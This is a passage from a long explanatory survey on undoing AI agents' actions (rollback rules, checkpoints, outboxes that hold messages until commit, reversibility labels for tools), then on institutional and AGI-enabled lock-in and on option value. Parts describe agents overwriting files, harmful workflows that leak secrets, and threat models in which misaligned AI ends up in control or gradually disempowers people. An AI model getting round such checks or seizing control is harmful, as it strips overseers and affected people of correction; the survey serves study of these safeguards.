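The agent then tries to hire a car, finds none, and has to abandon the trip. It undoes its steps in reverse order, sending the correction, then cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The traveller gets back £460 of the £500, but the client may already have moved another meeting. The order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could raise the price of a room that was still booked.

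The agent could have avoided most of this by doing the steps in a different order. If no car is available for one trip in ten, booking the hotel before the car costs an average of £4 per trip in cancellation fees. Booking a car with free cancellation first avoids those fees, and sending the email last means the client hears only about trips that are going ahead.

A compensating step, such as cancelling a hotel booking, can also fail, for instance because the hotel's website is down. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensating steps fail in a simulation of 600 jobs. Their system correctly identified the 43 jobs that had left effects behind. When they turned off the part that tracks these effects and ran the test again, the system wrongly recorded 36 jobs as having left none.

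### How far to roll back

A user may also change a request, or notice that the agent has misread it, while the agent is still working. Zhai and colleagues studied how much of its work an agent then has to undo. They classify actions as reversible, compensable, irreversible or idempotent, using the last term for actions that change nothing in the outside world, such as reading a file or searching for flights. These never need undoing, and the agent can always discard its own notes and reasoning.

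Zhai and colleagues define a task's *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If a task has six tools for searching and drafting, one for booking hotels and one for making payments, its ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. They infer that a task with n steps will include at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. At a ratio of 0.75, a 20-step task would include at least 5.

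That inference fails if the agent uses some tools more than others. An agent could take 19 search steps and make one payment, or have one payment tool among a hundred others and use it fifty times. The ratio describes the set of tools, so it is at most a rough guide to the risk of a particular task.

Their rule for rolling back is more useful. When a new instruction arrives, the agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for that action and all later ones, and makes a new plan. In one test run, an agent had done eight steps of research and drafting and then sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. When the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead, the agent kept the eight steps and compensated only for the proposal. Another agent that started over ran out of steps before it finished.

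Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the best point to return to, assuming that going back further never reduces the wasted work or the burden of compensation. But the proof doesn't consider repairing the error without going back. Suppose an agent emails the wrong arrival time to a client and then books a hotel that is still suitable. Under the rule, the agent would cancel the hotel for £40 and book it again, when sending the client a correction would have been enough.

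They tested the rule on simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports. The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3, and a separate copy of the model graded the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Return to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
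| Carry on under the new instruction, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule produced results about as good as a restart while discarding a fifteenth as many steps. However, it used 17% more tokens, so it preserved finished work without saving computation. The test also favored the rule, because the new instruction always arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was rarely more than one step to undo. In a simulation without a real model, where the instruction came after all such actions, the rule discarded 2.1 steps on average and a restart discarded 7.7.

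The gain in quality was less dependable. When only half the tools were idempotent or reversible, agents that undid nothing scored slightly higher than agents that followed the rule (2.96 against 2.84). Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.07 when they followed the rule and 2.08 when they ignored the user. After rolling back, an agent has to make a sound new plan, and weaker models often could not.

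### Checkpoints and branches

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that an agent can return to even if nobody has written compensating steps to undo the agent's actions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's working files and conversation together each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier checkpoint, write a note about what went wrong, and resume from there with the note.

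In one test of a software agent, the testers documented a small data loss. The agent had to repair a software library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that others could check that the library still rejected them. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six files with valid images. The agent then made new malformed files, which the library rejected, but their contents did not match the originals.

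An agent that restarted after each failure recovered the original files each time but lost the repairs it had made to the library, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts. An agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, but it returned to the checkpoint just before the mistake, kept both the repairs and the original files, and finished the task. Nobody outside the experiment lost anything, but a real user with no backup would have had only the agent's imitations of the files.

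AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from existing tests, and from 78.7% to 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. Many of the 82 tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, which may explain the larger gain. After each failed submission, the agent also saw the first requirement it had not met, and few users could supply such exact feedback. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or tokens, so the success rates do not account for how much extra of either the agent used.

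Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. Presumably the agents planned their next steps around files that no longer matched the conversation. Restoring the files but not the conversation raised the rate only to 65.9%, perhaps because the failed attempt continued to influence the model, as early wrong answers did in the split conversations described above.

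An agent can also start several branches from one checkpoint, such as one that plans a trip by train and another by air, and keep the better one. This is called forking, and it works well for files because each branch can have its own copy. But if both branches email the client, she receives two itineraries, and deleting the rejected branch does not withdraw its email.

### Holding outward effects until commit

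A system can delay an agent's outward actions, such as messages, until it *commits*, or makes the task's changes final. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds its outward actions in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the actions. Otherwise it discards both.

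One example is an agent that investigates a system failure by reading the server logs, summarising them and posting the summary to a staff chat channel. Each step is routine, but one log contains a secret access key, which the summary could reveal. Software that checks each action separately may treat the summary as an ordinary message to colleagues. Cordon records that the summary came from a log containing a secret, so it can stop the message before anybody reads it.

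Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Simpler defences, each tested on its own share of the workflows, stopped 14 of the actions in total and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks that Cordon was designed to catch, so the result does not predict how many accidents it would prevent in ordinary use. On selected harmless tasks from two standard tests, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, which shows that it did not simply block everything.

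Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks took 25% to 28% less time on average with Cordon, partly because it stopped some harmful tasks early. With the wait included, Cordon raised the average from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when the tester approved every request, and to 31.1 when the tester approved some and rejected others, an increase of about 22% in both cases. When the tester rejected every request, the average fell to 23.6 seconds. All these times come from the 45 harmful workflows, so they are little help in estimating the delay on routine work.

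Discarding the separate copy took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their files, typically left 73 differences from the original workspace because it does not remove new files that Git is not tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up removed those files but failed in the three trials where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

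Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, handles each class of action differently. For example, it books a flight and hotel immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations to continue, and cancels them if the trip falls through. It holds an email to a client and tells the agent that the message is queued. When several agents share an account, Atomix waits for earlier work on the same record to finish before committing. If the record has changed since an agent read it, the agent must retry with the new version.

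In 500 trials, the task failed or changed course before the agent should have sent an email. A saga sent the email anyway in 400 trials, and a system that restored a checkpoint and repeated the steps sent it in 200. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. Two other methods did equally well but needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

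Atomix's advantage was smaller when the only goal was to finish the task. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail during customer-service tasks for an online shop, which is far harsher than normal use. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly and the checkpoint method 53%, a difference of one task out of 30. Atomix added only 7.7 millionths of a second per step, while a typical tool call takes at least 50 thousandths of a second. That figure leaves out the work of classifying each tool correctly. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

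An agent cannot hold back an action if it needs the response before it can continue. For example, if a client has to choose a date before the agent can book a flight, the agent has to email the client first. Holding back actions also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will both happen. Suppose the agent has to pay a non-refundable deposit and email the client, and the mail server fails after the payment. Atomix retries the email and, if that fails, reports to the operator which action went through, but it cannot recover the deposit.

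### Deciding which tools can be undone

All these systems depend on somebody knowing what each tool does, and researchers disagree even about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Mohammadi and colleagues call it irreversible. An agent that follows the first label can send the message and correct it later, but one that follows the second has to wait before sending.

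Waghmare and Sufi have drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They start from their three conditions for exact restoration, described earlier (a full record, the authority to restore it and no outside observer). Their scheme has five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools with this draft label |
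|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Not possible | 115 |

By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore irreversible. But the labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with help from AI, and Sufi himself was the only reviewer. He looked at 150 tools, chosen so that the rarer classes were well represented, and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were more severe for 67 and were less severe for 6.

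The draft labels matched Sufi's review in about half the cases, but this doesn't measure their accuracy because nobody has established the right answers. The direction of the disagreement is more informative, since the draft called 31 of the sampled tools restorable and Sufi's review only two. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

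The experiments also show that whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. An agent that closes a browser tab may discard a form the user has half filled in. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. A single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

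Waghmare and Sufi found that better labels did not reduce requests for user approval, even though an agent could use them to make restorable changes without asking. In records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, they counted how often agents would have asked for permission under different rules. Agents would have asked 1,904 times under Waghmare and Sufi's system, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving copies of files before some edits removed only one request.

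Their system did catch more attacks. In 29 recorded runs where the researchers could identify the harmful action, it would have asked before all 29, while the simple rule would have asked before 18. It caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way for private data to leave. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, its count fell to 18.

### Later work and disclosed information

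Restoring a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work, as it did with the text files described earlier. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, a person then added a row, and the standard undo command deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Going back a fixed number of steps can remove the wrong work. In Git, programmers save changes in batches called commits. When a contributor added a commit after the agent's, an instruction to go back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

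A safer undo first checks that the agent's change is still the latest one. Suppose an agent raises a price from £20 to £25 and a colleague later sets it to £27. The instruction "set the price to £20" would erase the colleague's decision, while "set the price to £20 if it is now £25" would do nothing, and a person could then decide which price is right. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undo commands with a condition like this restored the old value when nobody had changed the agent's value, and left later changes alone. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when two people write at the same moment.

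Restoring a saved copy does not help once people have read something they should not have. If an agent posts a list of salaries to a company-wide channel, its operator can quickly delete the message, but the employees who opened it still know what their colleagues earn. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it.

Treating every leak as irreversible may be too strict for some kinds of information. A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless to anyone who has not already used it, but it cannot replace an employee's medical history. Labeling these two kinds of information differently could be useful, because an agent that handles passwords needs a fast way to change them, while one that handles medical records needs a check before it sends anything.

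### People outside the transaction

These systems restore files, accounts and bookings for the person or company that runs the agent. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo a request to an outside service. Atomix can cancel a booking, but the hotel and its other customers may already have responded to it. Waghmare and Sufi used local test files that no outsider could see, so their experiments could not detect harm to outsiders.

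Suppose the agent in the travel example had taken the hotel's last room, and another guest who tried to book an hour later paid £90 more elsewhere. When the agent cancels, the hotel gets its room back and the traveller loses £40, as expected from the compensating step. No log records the other guest's £90 loss, and neither the agent nor the hotel has any information about it.

A benefit agency that used an agent to process payroll matches would have a similar problem, because the agent could restore the tenant's claim perfectly after her eviction without reversing the eviction. Holding the stop in an outbox until the agency committed the decision would protect her better, since it would work like suspensive effect. But Cordon decides whether to commit by checking the user's intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. The user here is the agency, so the tenant's objection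 would delay the stop only if the agency's policy provided for it.

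## Lock-in across institutions and societies

A benefits agency can change how it treats disputed payments as long as it has staff who can decide claims without the software, a law that lets them do so, and people who can press the agency to act. If it loses all three, a faulty system may stay in place even though nobody chose to make it permanent. Some researchers think whole societies could lose the ability to change course in a similar way, and advanced AI could make the result last for millions of years.

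The evidence is weaker for larger claims. Losses of skill, authority and effective challenge have been seen in real organisations. Research on how beliefs lock in across a population consists of a mathematical model, simulations and some ambiguous data. Claims about whole societies and very long periods are conjecture, though some are carefully argued.

### How an institution loses the ability to change

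People who rely on help with a task can get worse at doing it alone. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall.

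An organisation also loses skill when experienced people leave. Suppose an agency has 40 caseworkers who can decide claims by hand, a quarter of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. About nine remain after five years and two after ten. If each can train two newcomers in a year, the agency could get back to 40 in two years starting from nine, or three years starting from two. The recovery time hardly grows until the last experienced caseworker leaves. After that, the agency has to relearn the work from old manuals or hire from another agency, if any still decides claims by hand.

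Regulators can be in the same position. Tran notes that they may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

Records and rules also change to fit the software. If a form has a box for the match result but none for the caseworker's doubts, after a few years the agency has no record of those doubts to test another method against. Laws can also make a system harder to reverse. Australia's home-care algorithm and Illinois's managed-care system both have laws behind them, so a manager can no longer undo either one alone, although a legislature can repeal the law.

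People who object to an automated process may lose the means to act against it. In Michigan, appeals against automated fraud findings became practically inaccessible. Workers have more power while their employer needs them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. They won limits on its use, but the studios still needed them to write scripts. A caseworkers' strike would put less pressure on an agency that has automated its casework.

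Basir argues formally that a system can reach institutional lock-in through repeated actions that are each permissible, but gives no data on how often this happens. Automation does not always have this result, since the Washington State and Los Angeles programmes described earlier kept their supportive purpose.

### A feedback loop between language models and their users

Developers train chatbots on what people write and prefer, and people then learn from the chatbots. A model may therefore repeat people's views back to them with added authority. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and proposes that this loop can lead a population to settle on a false belief.

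In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity, such as how common a disease is. Everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement each round. The AI also learns each person's estimate and stated confidence, and each person learns the AI's. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁ before using it, and people multiply the AI's by λ₂.

One unit of confidence held by the AI therefore adds λ₂ units to each person's. When all N − 1 people report back, it returns to the AI as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth if this product is at most 1, and almost surely never do if it is above 1. With 100 people and both factors at 0.05, the product is about 0.25, so the returned confidence shrinks each round. With both at 0.2, it is about 4, so confidence roughly quadruples each round. New measurements add evidence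 only at a steady rate, too slowly to correct the errors in the earliest measurements, which become permanent. Each person is double counting, because they treat the AI's view as independent evidence when it already includes their own.

The theorem proves that the error never disappears, but the error may be small. People's measurement errors are independent in the model, so the average of a hundred early measurements could be close to the truth. As Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, so adding users does not automatically push the product above 1. Fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion could also weaken the loop.

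Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion based on posts from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert whose views came only from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended up near one extreme. For example, the average opinion on whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these were language models with instructions on how far to trust the expert, and they received no new evidence about the topic. The simulation illustrates how lock-in might happen, but it doesn't measure how easily it happens to people.

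The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models, held through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations, grouped related ones into a tree of clusters, and scored how diverse the concepts in users' messages were. If the tree holds 10,000 concepts and, for any two that users mention, the smallest cluster containing both has 100 concepts, the score is log 100 / log 10,000, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

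Over the year, diversity on these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence was more consistent around the times when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches that Qiu and colleagues could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to lower diversity after the switches, but only two were statistically significant.

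Recycled beliefs are one possible cause of the drops. Another is that a new version writes different replies, which would change what users say next even if their opinions stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain of the cause. The data also do not show that anyone's beliefs became false or harder to correct. A randomised experiment that varied chatbots' answers could test the effect on users more directly.

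### Keeping a goal for millions of years

An institution that used AI to enforce a fixed goal could be harder to escape than a false belief, which a population might escape by trusting its source less. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goal for at least millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They count a feature of the future as locked in once the range of plausible long-run outcomes has shrunk sharply. They argue mostly about what would be possible and make no firm claim about how likely it is.

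The institution would first need to preserve its goal. If the goal were only written down, later readers would have to guess what its authors would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, the institution could store an entire artificial mind that understood the goal and consult it about new cases. Keeping several copies would protect against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

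A goal can be stored perfectly and still have an unclear meaning in new circumstances. A mind that learned what "democracy" meant in one century may have no clear answer about whether a political system invented in another is democratic. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies of the mind, giving them the facts in different orders, and comparing their answers. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose a safe compromise or avoid the question.

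To lock in a goal, an institution would also need AI systems that faithfully pursue it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough, because the systems would need only human-level ability and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive checks. They expect that AI systems with the wrong goals would end up in control if developers fail to solve the problem, so failure would not return people to ordinary politics.

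Even a faithful system might change its goals as it learned. The institution could reset systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or take majority votes among copies. These precautions work best against random changes. Copies of one system may share a flaw, much as lenders using the same model refuse the same applicants, and the majority would then be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their argument than about storage and defence, and admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. An institution determined to avoid drift could halt philosophy and technological progress, but it would then be unable to correct its own mistakes.

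Finally, nobody would be able to overthrow the institution, which Finnveden and colleagues assume already has unchallenged economic and military power. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals, and keep supplies and copies around the world in case of disaster. Whether it could gain that power seems more doubtful. Finnveden and colleagues describe a scenario in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, and consider disagreement among those powers a bigger obstacle than expense. They speculate that AI could help, because countries could jointly build systems to enforce a compromise that none could later break.

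One argument that lock-in is likely is that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% over a thousand years. But the yearly chance may not stay fixed. If it started at 0.1% and shrank by 1% of its value each year, the total chance over all future time would be only about 10%.

The philosopher William MacAskill discussed *value lock-in*, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he answers the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods. A post about the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists six developments that could make early choices last:

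- institutions that AGI enforces
- a global concentration of power
- widespread settlement of space
- the first immortal beings
- widespread design of new kinds of beings
- the ability of beings to change themselves in major and lasting ways

MacAskill is "not very confident" that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them would be very valuable. To steer them, people would need to know which actions help and that the effects will last. In the market with two competing technologies described earlier, one early buyer can permanently tip the outcome without knowing it. MacAskill claims that the effects he describes would have a predictable expected value, which seems harder to establish than their persistence.

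### Losing control without one irreversible act

A society might also become locked in without anyone trying to make its arrangements permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people because people can vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions would need people less, and voting and consumer choice could also lose force.

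Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce, earning average wages, cuts revenue by 40%. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and wages supply only 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by 5%. Strikes are still legal, and the government may never have meant to weaken them, but it can now ignore them more easily.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how investment in human skills could fall as those skills earn less, and how the law could become too complex for people to follow without AI. Economic power also shapes culture and politics, so people who lose influence in one area can lose it in the others. A society might be able to reverse any one of these changes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the combined loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". They published a version of their paper at a machine-learning conference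 in 2025 as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. No society has yet run without human labour, so the central claim remains conjecture.

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organise, causing developments to branch or reverse. His examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, so these revolts are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. Jedlička's point about differences between countries may be stronger. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and more social protection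 than many places, so a permanent global loss of control would require very different political systems to fail in the same way.

Another critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will understand a slow change better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI to respond. This is a reasonable argument for not trying to solve every problem in advance. But organisations often respond slowly even to errors they know about. Australia's employment department took about ten months after a legal warning to pause the benefit cancellations described earlier, which involved only one rule and 964 identifiable people. A gradual loss of influence across a whole society would be harder to identify, and no single department would be responsible for fixing it.

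A commenter in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objects that corrigible AI, roughly meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem. How much this would help depends on which people the AI obeys. A benefit agency's system could accept every correction from the agency while ignoring the tenant's. Other critics expect people to keep their votes and company shares, and to use honest AI advisers to notice when an institution stops serving them. Those safeguards would be strong if ownership were broad and governments still had to obey voters, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay that responsive.

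### What people have undone, and what they entrench on purpose

Rulers have often been wrong about how long their regimes would last. China's first emperor expected his dynasty to continue for ten thousand generations, but it fell about 15 years after he unified the country. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that regimes have fallen through foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technologies and rebellion, and that AGI could remove each of these causes. Automated soldiers would not change sides, for example. The death of leaders may matter less than it seems, since an analysis they cite suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

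Societies can also reverse entrenched choices about technology. The United States had more than twenty railway gauges before the Civil War, according to Jedlička. In 1886, railways across the American South took about two days to convert more than 11,000 miles of track to a gauge compatible with the northern network. They had prepared for months, and their owners were able to agree on a date. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

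These reversals are a good reason to doubt confident predictions of permanence. They are weaker evidence about a world government with automated defences, because outsiders caused several of them. But somebody would have to create that government first, probably while it still depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse to help.

People also choose some kinds of lock-in for protection. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block a change. Germany's post-war constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its guarantee of human dignity. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* won their hearings under the constitutional right to due process, which New York could not repeal by passing an ordinary law. A claimant with little political influence may be safer with a right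 like this than with a rule that a hostile majority can change.

Entrenchment can also protect an injustice. The original US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until the same year. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a lasting institution could allow changes only from an approved source, such as a democratic vote or moral reflection. This would fix the procedure and leave the results open, but the institution's founders would still have to decide who could take part, and they could exclude the people affected, as enslaved people were excluded from voting on the import clause.

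## When keeping a decision open is worth its cost

Most decisions about a claim, a loan or a piece of software need no constitutional protection against change, but keeping them open has drawbacks. An agency that wants to be able to withdraw a new system has to keep trained staff and old records, and an agency that waits for better evidence delays decisions for its applicants.

### The value of waiting to learn

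Economists began to put a value on this flexibility in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to loggers. The authorities could preserve the forest and still fell it later, but once they felled it, they effectively could not bring it back. If they may learn something that would change their decision, preservation is therefore worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, and the difference is called option value. Henry (1974) also developed the idea, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

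Fisher listed three conditions under which keeping a decision open has value, quoted in Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the argument to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that buys a specialised machine cannot get most of the money back, so by buying it gives up the chance to wait for news about prices or demand. Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as a cost of buying, which means a project with a positive expected profit can still be premature.

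The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices like the forest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

### An example over two periods

Suppose an agency is considering a measure, such as a new rule for matching records. The measure has a 0.8 chance of being right, in which case it yields 20 in each period it operates. If it is wrong, it does permanent harm of 100, no matter when it starts. After one period, the agency will know whether the measure is right.

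| Choice | If right | If wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 40 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait one period, then act only if right | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Act now, and reverse after one period if wrong | 40 | −40 | 24 |

Acting now is worth 12 to the agency if it can't reverse the decision later, but waiting is worth 4 more. Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 16 in the first period but avoids an expected harm of 20.

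In the last row, the agency can reverse the measure after one period, but by then the measure has done harm of 30, and reversal costs another 10. Acting now is then worth 24, which is 8 more than the best alternative. The agency should therefore pay up to 8 in advance for reversibility. For example, keeping staff who can still decide claims by hand would be worthwhile at a price of 5, but not at 10.

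Let p be the chance that the measure is right, b its benefit per period, H the permanent harm, h the harm before reversal and c the cost of reversal. The three choices are worth

- 2pb − (1 − p)H for acting with no way back,
- pb for waiting, and
- 2pb − (1 − p)(h + c) for acting reversibly.

With the other inputs held fixed, irreversible action would become better than waiting if b rose above 25, H fell below 80, or p rose above about 83%. Reversible action would become worse than waiting if the cost of reversal rose above 50 or p fell below two-thirds.

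The cost of reversal can also rise after the agency has decided. In *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, the software blogger fffej gives the example of feature flags, settings that switch parts of a program on and off. A team picks a supplier for them, believing it could switch back in a couple of days. Then the data scientists use the flags to run experiments, the release system hooks into them and a dashboard starts reading them. In the two-period example, reversing a wrong measure prevents only 70 of further harm, so the agency would leave it in place once reversal costs more than 70. fffej recommends testing the exit from time to time, and letting an option expire when it is worth less than its upkeep.

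### When reversibility is worth nothing

If no new information will ever arrive, the agency has no reason to reverse the measure after one period, so acting now is worth 12 whether or not the measure is reversible. Waiting doesn't help either, because acting a period late without new information would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, or −4.

Reversibility is also worthless if nobody acts on the information when it arrives. Australian officials kept Robodebt running for about two years after tribunals ruled against it. If the agency would reverse a wrong measure with probability q, acting now is worth 12 + 12q, which is more than the 16 from waiting only if q is above one-third. An agency that nearly always defends its existing systems should therefore wait for the evidence, even if the law lets it reverse at any time.

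This assumes that the agency would act on the same evidence more readily before starting than afterwards, which seems realistic. Sunstein describes an American case about building in an unspoilt area, in which Judge Stephen Breyer considered when courts should halt a project that had begun without a proper environmental study. Breyer thought officials were less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they had just started. A late study might therefore change nothing, although officials would still have the legal power to stop.

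The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that information arrives over time, whether or not anybody develops the land. Lenders, by contrast, learn about repayment only from people they approve. If the agency in the example can learn only by trying the measure, waiting is worth 0 and reversibility adds 12 instead of 8, which is the argument for a trial that the agency can end.

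The value of information also depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the measure is irreversible and the agency has already decided to wait, learning the truth is worth 16, because otherwise the agency would never act. If it would have acted now, learning the truth is worth only 4, the difference between 12 and 16. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision. In this example, an agency deciding how much to spend on a study should use the value of 4.

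### Delay can be irreversible too

So far, waiting has only postponed a benefit, but it can also do permanent harm. An older person who goes without home care for a period, for example, may fall and never live at home again. Suppose taking the right measure one period late causes a permanent loss of L. Waiting is then worth 16 − 0.8L, so even a fairly small loss, anything above 5, makes waiting worse than making an irreversible decision at once.

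Sunstein makes this point about environmental policy, where people often treat irreversibility as a reason for caution. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early. But a country cannot recover the money it spends on cuts, which favours waiting, and it may turn to nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. The decision has to depend on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. For climate change, Sunstein concludes that this comparison justifies investing more in cutting emissions.

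American appeals courts faced the same difficulty. For years some of them presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, and readily halted projects that broke environmental law. They made an exception when halting a project would itself cause irreparable harm, for example by keeping loggers from removing diseased trees before the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

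*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precautionary approach as giving something up to freeze the status quo while information comes in. Like suspensive effect, such a freeze protects a claimant whose benefit is about to stop but leaves a new applicant without any benefit.

Another argument for delay is that later generations will be richer and know more, so they will make better decisions. This argument applies better to a problem that lasts a century than to the case of an 84-year-old applicant, who may not live long enough to benefit from a later decision.

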